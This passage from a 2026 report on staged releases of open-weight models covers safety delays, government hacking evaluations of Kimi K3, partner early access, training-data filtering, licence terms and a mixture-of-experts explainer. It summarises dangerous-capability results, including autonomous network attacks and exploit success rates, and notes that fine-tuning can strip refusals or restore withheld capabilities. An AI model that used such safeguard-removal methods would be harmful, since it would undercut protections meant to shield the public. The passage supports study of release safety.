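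The licence for GLM-5.3 gives Z.ai some influence over its largest competitors even after publication. It follows the MIT licence almost word for word, with one added condition. A company that sells access to the model as a service must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition is presented as a safety measure, but it depends on the size of the company and not on the risk. It exempts small hosts that never check for abuse and covers large cloud companies that have a department for it. The best safety argument for the threshold is that large hosts reach more people.

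Publicity is another reason to separate the launch from the download, since each can attract its own coverage. Moonshot AI treated the Kimi K3 download as a second launch. Before the weights were released, its *Kimi K3* (2026) page on Hugging Face had a countdown clock and offered an email "the moment the weights are public". With a little under two days left, 230 people were waiting, a small audience for such a prominent model.

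A shortage of computing power, by contrast, gives a developer a reason to release the weights. Three days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could host the model on their own machines, and Chan expected large platforms such as Databricks to do so. He also said that US export controls on advanced chips had limited Chinese laboratories' computing capacity, which made open weights more attractive to them.

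So a developer with spare capacity earns more by waiting, while one that has run out may gain by publishing early. Moonshot did not bring the date forward, however. It published the weights on 27 July, about a week after it paused subscriptions. (Krywko gives the launch date as 17 July, a day later than the one in the table, which would make the whole wait ten days.)

Engineering work may explain some of the wait for the weights. Kimi K3 had a new architecture, and other hosts may have needed to change their software before they could run it. This explanation fits GLM-5.3 poorly, because that model kept the architecture of GLM-5.2, which others were already running.

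### Telling a safety delay from a marketing one

A developer's stated reason is weak evidence, because calling a model dangerous also advertises it. Critics made this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, and Z.ai's launch gave them further grounds for it. The company compared its model with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 and, as Baptista and Chen noticed, borrowed the language of Anthropic's limited-access scheme, Project Glasswing. Z.ai's shares fell by nearly 4 per cent that day, so if the company hoped to impress investors, it did not succeed at first.

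Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, took the safety reason more seriously. Wagner knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights before, and thought the announcement suggested that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. Concordia had written its framework for open-weight risk with Z.ai, so Wagner was not a neutral observer. Still, a public promise has some value because outsiders can now ask Z.ai what it tested, and can ask for an explanation if it releases weights without a delay next time.

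Better evidence would be a release condition, set before testing, that the model could have failed. For example, the developer could promise to postpone the download if partners got the model to assist with attacks more often than a stated limit. Z.ai instead announced the tests and the approximate release date together. It may have been confident of the results or planned to release the weights regardless. A delay with a published explanation would have been much more informative than a release on schedule.

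Outsiders could also compare the model before and after the wait, but the hosted model's filters could distort the results. Suppose an evaluator sends the same harmful requests to the hosted model in the first week and to the downloaded model, which has no filters around it, in the third. If the downloaded model answers more of the requests, the missing filters could be the whole explanation, even if Z.ai had improved the weights. The evaluator would need access to the unfiltered model at launch. Z.ai could run this comparison itself, or let one of its security partners do it, and publish the two refusal rates.

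Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, and a delay helps them most if they use it to fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. Four days into the wait, Z.ai had disclosed about 2 per cent of the flaws on its ledger. Maintainers may already have fixed many of the others, because finders often withhold details until users have had time to install a fix. A count of the flaws fixed by 28 August would show how much of a head start defenders got.

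A company's reasons for delaying the weights should become clearer over several releases. If safety determines the wait, Z.ai should hold back the models that are best at exploitation and publish weaker ones quickly. Its different treatment of GLM-5.3 and Flash would fit this pattern if Flash is much worse at exploitation, but two models are too few to establish it. If the reasons are mainly commercial, the wait should depend more on demand for the model and on how many customers the company has the computing power to serve.

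## What partners do with early access

Some partners use early access to test a model for dangerous capabilities, while others use it to prepare to run the model, so they need different things from the developer. Some partners also get deeper access than ordinary customers.

| Partner | What it usually receives | What it does | What the developer or public gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Hosted access, sometimes with the host's safeguards off | Test for dangerous skills, such as hacking | Test results, sometimes in a public report |
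| Security defenders | Hosted access, sometimes with fewer restrictions | Look for flaws in important software and fix them | Repaired software and reports on the model's skill |
| Hosting companies and makers of serving software | The model's design and often its weights | Adapt their software and check its output | A service that works on launch day |
| Chip makers | The same | Write fast low-level code for their chips | Lower running costs |

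Outsiders can also test a model during the holding period without being anyone's partner, since many tests need only a customer account.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills. The assessment on NIST's website mentions no special arrangement with Moonshot, so the two bodies may have used much the same hosted model that paying customers used.

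On ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, their scores of 32 per cent for Kimi K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month, matched Z.ai's figures. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious outcome on the test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

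The institutes also had the model attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

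Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done this in earlier tests, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. With one success in ten, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route through it. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

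Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this, so refusals are unlikely to explain its lower scores. It was the only model tested with its ordinary safeguards, because the institutes had switched off the hosts' safeguards on the American models to measure their full skill.

The assessment's main finding, which the press repeated, was that Kimi K3 performed far below the best closed models. But the marginal risk of publishing its weights depended on how it compared with GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did better on both tests, so its release would make somewhat more hacking skill freely available.

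The institutes ran only some of their tests because of what they called "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". As a result, they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking skill on ExploitBench alone, and it was less certain than the estimates for other models. They did not elaborate on the hosting problem. One possible reason is that a hosted test sends its questions to the developer's servers, and a government may not want to reveal unpublished tests to a foreign company.

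UK AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were out, according to its study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Those tests include 70 shorter tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). The institute did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models in that study, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. An evaluator can avoid those services only after the weights are published, unless the developer supplies them privately.

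The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot published the weights on schedule, along with a technical report and some of its software for running the model. The institutes had no power to delay the release, and their assessment made no recommendation for or against it. Nobody outside Moonshot knows whether a worse result would have changed the company's plans.

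Even so, the assessment was unusually early. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published its findings on 17 July, a month after Z.ai had released the weights. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) appeared on 8 December, also a month after the model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. This result was much more worrying than the one for Kimi K3, but it was published too late for Moonshot to respond by withholding the weights.

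### What each level of access can show

An evaluator with ordinary hosted access tests the whole service and, as with GLM-5.3, cannot tell the model's own refusals from the effect of the host's filters. Without the filters, the evaluator can see what the unaltered model can do and how often it refuses, which is also what a casual downloader would find.

A more determined downloader would fine-tune the model. If the host offers fine-tuning through its API, an evaluator can learn something about how further training changes the model's skills and refusals. But the host chooses which training methods to offer, can reject harmful training data and can close the account, so the results show what a customer could do under the host's supervision.

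With the full weights, an evaluator can train the model further on any data, with any method, change how it runs and examine its internal computations. Only this level of access lets the evaluator do everything a downloader can. This difference matters when interpreting a good safety score. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST cautions that the tests covered only manipulation through prompts, and people who run the model themselves have other ways to manipulate it.

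Even with the weights, testers can show what a model can do more easily than what it can't. UK AISI thought it had probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models it tested, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. People who download the weights have no deadline and can use better tools as they appear. Kimi K3 completed the attack on the simulated network once, which shows that it can do so under those conditions. It scored 0 out of 41 on code execution, but that shows only that the unaltered model failed with the institutes' setup.

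Giving evaluators the weights creates extra copies that could leak. For gpt-oss, OpenAI kept the worst-case fine-tuning in-house and had three independent expert groups review its method, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions. Reviewing only the method avoids sending the fine-tuned model to reviewers, but they have to trust the developer to carry out the training properly.

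### Getting a model ready to run

Hosting companies want a model early because a new design can require new code, both in the serving software they use to run it and in the kernels, the low-level code that makes its calculations fast on particular chips. Serving software, such as the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang, loads the weights and handles requests from many users at once, and it must carry out exactly the calculations the model's design calls for. Chip makers and others write the kernels.

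Mistakes in this work can be hard to notice. DeepSeek released its V4 models in late April 2026. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that part of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving software, could handle only models with an internal width of 4,096 numbers, while the larger V4 model had a width of 7,168. At first an error check stopped the program. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without fixing the problem, and for more than a week the software ran but produced corrupted text on its default settings.

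OpenAI tried to prevent such problems with gpt-oss. Before the August 2025 launch, it worked with 14 hosting and software partners, including Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS, Hugging Face and vLLM, and with the chip makers Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Groq. It also learned from the early users AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake about practical uses, such as running the models on an organisation's own machines to protect its data and fine-tuning them on specialised datasets.

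Early access did not guarantee consistent results across hosts. Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, warned at launch that results could vary because hosts had implemented the model differently, as quoted by the blogger ndurner in *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released*. OpenAI had checked the vLLM version and expected no trouble with it. Safety evaluators who use a faulty host may underestimate the model.

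Details of gpt-oss leaked before its release. OpenAI's launch post includes a demonstration in which a user mentions the leak and asks gpt-oss-120b how many experts (the subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model) it has in each layer. The model searches the web and finds an article with the correct answer, 128. OpenAI did not identify the source, and the leak in the demonstration concerned the model's design, not its weights.

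Preparing a model for launch can involve sharing its weights with many companies. Suppose that all 18 of OpenAI's hosting, software and chip partners had received the weights and that each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak would be about 17 per cent. A leak a few days early does little harm if the developer has already decided to publish, but a leak while it is still testing the model takes away its option to cancel the release. A developer can limit this danger by finishing its safety tests before it sends the weights to hosting companies.

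### Who got DeepSeek V4 early

Developers can also use early access to favour some companies over others. In February 2026, two unnamed sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chip makers several weeks to prepare for V4 but had not shown the model to Nvidia or AMD. *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) calls this a break from standard practice. DeepSeek did not comment, and Reuters could not establish the reason. Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to disadvantage American hardware and models in China.

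Later events support the story's claim about Huawei. The Hangzhou municipal government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek announced at launch that V4 already ran on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese company, supported the model on the first day, which TrendForce describes as the first time Chinese chips had collectively done so. Before then, only Nvidia had offered first-day support, and other chip makers typically followed months later.

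Shan and colleagues found that vLLM and SGLang ran V4 on Nvidia chips as soon as it came out, mostly without major problems. But on AMD's MI355X, the larger V4 model produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, far slower than people read. AMD's engineers increased the model's speed more than 100 times within 26 days.

If Reuters' sources were right about both companies, a lack of early access cannot by itself explain AMD's trouble. Shan and colleagues suggest AMD's less mature software was the likely cause. The vLLM and SGLang teams may have received V4 early even if Nvidia did not, or DeepSeek may have given Nvidia access in the two months between the Reuters report and the launch. Either way, Nvidia's customers lost little. Withholding a model from chip makers seems to hurt a company with weaker software much more than the market leader, though even that damage may last only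 weeks.

### The US order on government access

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that tells agencies to design, with developers, a voluntary framework for early government access to advanced AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this with the help of a classified test of hacking skills. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose other "trusted partners" for early access.

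The order counts the 30 days back from the release to the other trusted partners, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The public might therefore wait considerably longer. Even 30 days is longer than any of the 2026 holding periods for open-weight models described above.

The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. The existing agreements under which CAISI tests major developers' models before release are voluntary too, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

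Officials can still influence a release without the legal power to block it. Later in June, OpenAI initially limited its closed model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that the government had cleared. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described this as voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default". Critics called the arrangement an informal licensing system that had no published criteria or right of appeal and would let officials favour some companies. The order's process gives developers only limited protection against this. They receive the government's assessments only "as appropriate", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that developers have few ways to challenge a decision that their model is covered.

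The order's trusted partners are meant to include defenders who can use a new model to protect critical infrastructure, much like the security partners Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3. Defenders lose their exclusive access to an open-weight model once the public can download it. They may gain more time from the lag between closed and open models. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had hacking skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders who can use the best closed models therefore get months to prepare, and a two-week preview of an open-weight model adds little. The preview is more useful to defenders who lack such access or whose requests a closed model refuses.

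The order does not mention open weights, so its text could cover an open-weight model. The framework that followed in August covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to people briefed on it who spoke to the news site Axios. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. Officials told companies that the framework might later include open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

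Testing before release matters most for the excluded models, because their developers can't withdraw them afterward. For now the exclusion may make little difference in the United States, since American open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones and might not count as state of the art anyway. The framework was also never likely to cover the strongest Chinese models, because it depends on companies cooperating with the US government. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework was the wrong tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

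To prevent leaks, the framework requires high-security storage and detailed records of who uses each model. But the White House has kept the document private, which gives large companies another advantage. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, officials showed it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI but largely left out open-source developers. A small developer would therefore find it harder to prepare if officials extended the framework to open weights.

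The government still had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to some American models, but could still test a Chinese model like Kimi K3 as soon as the developer opened a hosted service.

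## Withholding components, capabilities and usage rights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still permanently withhold the training data, its newest model, a capability or some usage rights. Some of these limits last much better than others. Users cannot download a dataset that the developer never released, but they can sometimes train a missing capability back into the weights, and a licence restrains only people who are willing to follow it or afraid of being sued.

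### What developers leave out

| What the developer holds back | Example | What a downloader cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and code | Meta's Llama 2, July 2023 | Check what the model learned from, or repeat the training |
| The base model | OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | Start their own post-training from the original base model |
| The largest or newest model | Meta's Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Run or alter the developer's strongest model |
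| An output type | Meta's Chameleon, June 2024 | Generate images with the published model |
| Commercial rights | Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026 | Sell access to the model above a certain revenue without an agreement |

A developer can also leave out some of the network's own layers or experts.

Developers withhold training data more often than any other component. Publishing it would help competitors and could invite copyright claims. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot's launch post for that model gave no information about its training data or computing power, so readers could not attribute the model's gains to anything more specific than more and better post-training.

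OpenAI published gpt-oss only in its post-trained form, without the base model. A base model is useful to developers who want to build their own assistant, because it has not yet been trained to follow a particular style or refuse requests. This also means that it has no trained-in safeguards when it is released. Fine-tuning can move a post-trained model back towards simply continuing text, but it does not recover the base model's weights.

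Withholding an output type can be a weak restriction. Meta's researchers built Chameleon to read and produce both text and images, but the version they released accepted both and produced only text. A month later, Chern and colleagues (2024) restored image output with a small amount of fine-tuning in *Anole*, so most of what the model needed to produce images was apparently still in the weights.

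### Meta's open and closed models

Meta has mostly released or withheld whole models. It published the weights of its Llama models, up to Llama 4 in April 2025. On 8 April 2026, it launched Muse Spark, which people could use in the Meta AI app and on Meta's website but could not download. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* calls this a sharp break with Meta's earlier approach. Selected partners could try the model through a private API preview. Fortune (2026) considered this arrangement even more proprietary than that of rivals' paid models.

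Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 18 for Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick. The Decoder suggested that Meta kept Muse Spark closed because it needed to start earning back its enormous spending on computing and staff.

Publishing Muse Spark also posed a safety problem. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a version that runs several agents in parallel. In tests without safeguards, Meta could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk for either this version or Muse Spark itself. With safeguards, it rated the risk as moderate or lower, but that rating applied to a chat service on Meta's own servers, not to a downloadable copy.

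Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said at the launch that the company planned to open later versions. Meta began with a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics processor. Meta trained it on Muse Spark's outputs. This technique, called distillation, passes on some of a model's skill without releasing its weights. Meta also promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2.

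That version, Muse Spark Open, came out on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Days earlier, Meta had announced Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it kept closed. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) ranked Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional tests and roughly level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

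Muse Spark Open is an older version than the hosted Muse Spark, since Meta had already introduced Muse Spark 1.3. It has also had extra safety post-training, which, according to the model card, makes it more robust against misuse when it runs without a host's guardrails. Meta recommends that anyone who deploys the model add guardrails suited to their use.

When the open model scored below Muse Spark 1.3, many observers suspected that the safety training had damaged it. Lambert thought it much more likely that Meta had started from version 1.2, in which case the loss would be only one point on the Artificial Analysis index. The title of *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), from PyTorch, the machine-learning software project that Meta founded, supports his explanation. One point is a small loss if the safety training works, but the index measures general ability, not how well the added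 refusals survive fine-tuning.

Meta withheld its best model, Muse Wonder, and published Muse Spark Open, which was weaker than some models people could already download. Lambert placed Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. This makes the release fairly easy to defend on grounds of marginal risk, although a model with a middling general score could still be unusually good at one dangerous task. Withholding Muse Wonder also suits Meta commercially, because competitors cannot host it.

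Withholding the newest model can become a slow form of staged release. Six months after Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, people could download a later version of it. Meta has good reason to keep releasing more capable models as its closed ones improve, but it has no obligation to do so, and outsiders cannot plan around a release that has no date.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

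A developer can also try to publish a model that never properly learned a dangerous skill. Refusal training leaves the skill in the weights, where fine-tuning can bring it out again. If the developer removes the relevant material from the data before training, an adversary has to supply what is missing. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

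Moonshot removed material at a later stage, while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. As Moonshot increased this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier reports that the company traced the improvement to two sources. One was security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between the first training run and post-training. The other was security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

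It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and succeeds if it makes the target run code the model has chosen. It has three attempts at each task.

The version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released model 81.0 per cent, and Kimi K3 33.3 per cent. Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. Removing the security data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model is still a capable attacker, since it solved about four in five tasks.

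The cut looks more useful when K3.1 Pro is compared with other open models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's score for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival, as 85.7 per cent. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the cuts, but the released version fell slightly below it. At least on this test, Moonshot avoided releasing a model that was better at hacking than the strongest one already available to download.

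Moonshot's own standard is looser. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, so an open model could be far ahead of every other open model and still meet the standard, as long as some closed model was better.

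Moonshot said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in UK AISI's December tests, though neither model completed the hardest simulated network. But Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. When one company restricts a skill to selected customers and another publishes weights with the same skill, it becomes much more widely available, even if the published model is no more capable than the best existing ones.

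Like Z.ai, Moonshot argued that open models help defenders, especially those responsible for old software that rarely gets a security review. It may also have taken its government into account. Baptista reports that a week before the launch, China had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities.

Removing the data had only a modest effect because finding a flaw takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot deliberately kept the general coding tasks. K3.1 Pro also started from Kimi K3, which had already learned from whatever security text was in its training data. Still, few developers have published a comparison of the same model with and without such data, and Maier suggests asking other developers to do the same.

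### "Deep Ignorance" and filtering from the start

Filtering has worked better for biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text on topics relevant to biological weapons. The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which took little compute. Documents that contained enough of these terms then went to a small classifier trained to judge whether a text belonged to the unwanted subject.

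The filtered models contained much less knowledge about the dangerous topics. They were substantially resistant to up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas safeguards that developers add after the first training run had typically failed within a few dozen steps. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated skills.

The filtering also needed little computing power, which Casper and colleagues put at less than 1 per cent of the amount used to train the model. They note, however, that the filtering removed many harmless documents as well. This loss might matter more to a larger developer if the documents included much of what its customers in medicine or biology needed.

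These results come from small models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times as large. A bigger model may learn more from each document, so the few texts that the filter misses could matter more. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering. An amateur would struggle to collect 300 million tokens on one subject, but developers train large models on trillions, and a well-funded adversary could continue training past 300 million.

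O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering removes knowledge from a model's memory but not its ability to read and reason about a document. A person who runs the model privately decides which documents and tools to connect. K3.1 Pro can take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for several long textbooks, so a gap in such a model's memory may be fairly easy to fill.

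This limit matters even more for hacking. An attacker usually has the target program and can often get its source code. Moonshot's test provides both, so it mostly measures the model's skill at working with code, which is hard to filter out of a coding assistant.

Evidence from other models is mixed. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, cite a second success, in which Chen and colleagues (2025) used filtering to reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. But Casper's group also reports that one filtering method was ineffective for gpt-oss. They cannot easily explain the difference, because model cards often omit how much data a developer removed and how much compute it used for filtering.

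They interpret the research as showing that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but filtering out a niche topic, or a tendency such as toxicity, does not. They leave open whether filtering could limit hacking skill without weakening the skills defenders need. Moonshot's result from October 2026 is some evidence that filtering can reduce hacking skill a little, but it does not test the method in *Deep Ignorance* because Moonshot did not start again from an untrained model.

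A developer may learn that its training-data filter failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to repeat the run. Filters also have to handle many languages and texts that are harmful only in some contexts. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because models can piece together knowledge that no single document states.

### What the licences permit

A licence sets out what people may do with the files they download. The MIT licence and Apache 2.0, both originally written for software, permit almost everything, including commercial use, modification and resale.

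The MIT licence, which Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3-Flash, is only a few sentences long. Users must keep the copyright notice and licence text with any copies, and the developer gives no warranty. Apache 2.0, which covers gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer, is longer and deals with patents explicitly. Each contributor grants users a licence to any of its patents that its contribution necessarily infringes. Users lose those patent rights if they sue anyone claiming that the work infringes their own patents. Apache 2.0 also requires users to mark files they have changed.

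Moonshot moved away from these terms in two steps. In July 2025, it licensed Kimi K2 under the MIT wording, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces, with one added condition. Very large commercial products had to display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026). A year later, it wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, with a restriction on hosting.

| Licence | Who needs a separate agreement | Who must display the model's name | Limits on purpose |
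|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Kimi K3 | Hosting businesses with group revenue above $20 million over any 12 months | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Only that use must be lawful |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies with revenue above $20 million a month | All products that use it | An acceptable use policy |

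The Kimi K3 licence, which Moonshot posted on Hugging Face, applies the hosting rule to any business that lets others run or fine-tune language models with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. All revenue of the company and its affiliates counts towards the $20 million, whether or not it comes from AI. A company above the threshold needs Moonshot's agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

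A cloud company with $30 million in annual revenue that sells API access to other models would need an agreement even to use K3 in its own customer-service chatbot. A retailer with $5 billion in revenue could build the same chatbot without one, because products with a built-in model do not count as hosting. The chatbot might have to display the name "Kimi K3" if enough people used it. Purely internal use is exempt from both rules, as is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

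The newsletter Interconnected calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Z.ai's threshold for GLM-5.3 is 500 times higher. Moonshot's rule makes sense as a way to earn money from other hosts, and Lambert says such clauses are meant to lead to revenue-sharing agreements. The rule does little for safety because, unlike Z.ai's licence, it does not require a security review.

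*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026) compares this approach to Meta's approach for Llama, which based its limit on a product's number of users. For Muse Spark Open, Meta now uses revenue too. The Muse Spark Open licence also covers the model's outputs and anything built from the model, so a company that trains another model on its text could be bound by the same terms, though Lambert considers the law here ambiguous.

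### What a licence can enforce after download

A licence is most effective against companies that operate in public. Moonshot can easily see which cloud platforms advertise Kimi K3, and those platforms could lose money in court and have reasons to stay on good terms with a supplier. The model's size also helps enforcement, because its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and most people who want to use it will therefore go through a host. The exemption for certified partners gives large customers another reason to choose a host that has signed an agreement.

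Users seem to comply much less with the smaller conditions. Lambert observes that almost nobody displays the names Meta and Moonshot ask for. He expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations of the Muse Spark Open licence, which no court has tested. Rules about outputs are even harder to enforce, because a developer would have to show that text in someone else's training data came from its model.

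An acceptable use policy gives Meta grounds to act against a company that openly offers a forbidden service, but it is as little use against someone who runs the model privately as the research licence was after the LLaMA leak.

Stricter terms on a new model also don't change the terms of earlier models. Apache 2.0 grants an irrevocable copyright licence, provided users keep to its conditions. If Meta regretted choosing that licence for Muse Glimmer, it could publish the next version under different terms, but people who already had Glimmer could keep using, altering and sharing it under Apache 2.0.

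## How a sparse mixture-of-experts model works

A sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open all use this design. Developers usually report both the model's total parameters and its active parameters, which are the ones it uses for a single token.

### One token in one layer

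Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. The layer adds the result of each part to the vector.

In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward block. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the usual modern form, which has three weight matrices, here called *G*, *U* and *D*:

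*F*(*x*) = *D* (swish(*G* *x*) ⊙ *U* *x*)

*G* and *U* each turn the token's vector *x* into a list of intermediate numbers. The block applies a fixed function called swish to each number in *G*'s list, multiplies the two lists number by number (the ⊙ sign), and uses *D* to turn the result into a vector the same length as *x*.

An MoE layer replaces this block with *N* blocks of the same form, the experts *E*₁ to *E*ₙ, each with its own weights. It also has a router, which is usually a single small matrix *W* with one row per expert. The layer then processes a token in five steps:

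1. The router computes a score for every expert: *h* = *W* *x*.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1: *p*ᵢ = exp(*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*h*ⱼ).
3. The layer selects the *k* experts with the highest values.
4. It divides each selected value by the sum of the selected values. The results are the gates *g*ᵢ, which again add up to 1.
5. It runs only the selected experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its gate: *y* = Σ *g*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*).

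Some designs skip the fourth step and use the softmax values directly as gates. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes one such design.

In a small example with four experts and *k* = 2, a token has the vector (1, 2) and the router's four rows are (0, 1), (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1).

| Expert | Router score | Softmax | Gate | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.609 | 0.731 | (1, 2) |
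| 2 | 1.0 | 0.224 | 0.269 | (3, −1) |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.136 | None | Not computed |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.030 | None | Not computed |

The layer's output is 0.731 × (1, 2) + 0.269 × (3, −1), or about (1.54, 1.19). Expert 3 came fairly close to being selected, but the layer never runs it, so it contributes nothing.

Each MoE layer has its own experts and its own router, which chooses among them for each token. Expert 3 in one layer has no special connection to expert 3 in the next. The next token may go to entirely different experts.

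### Why training can collapse onto a few experts

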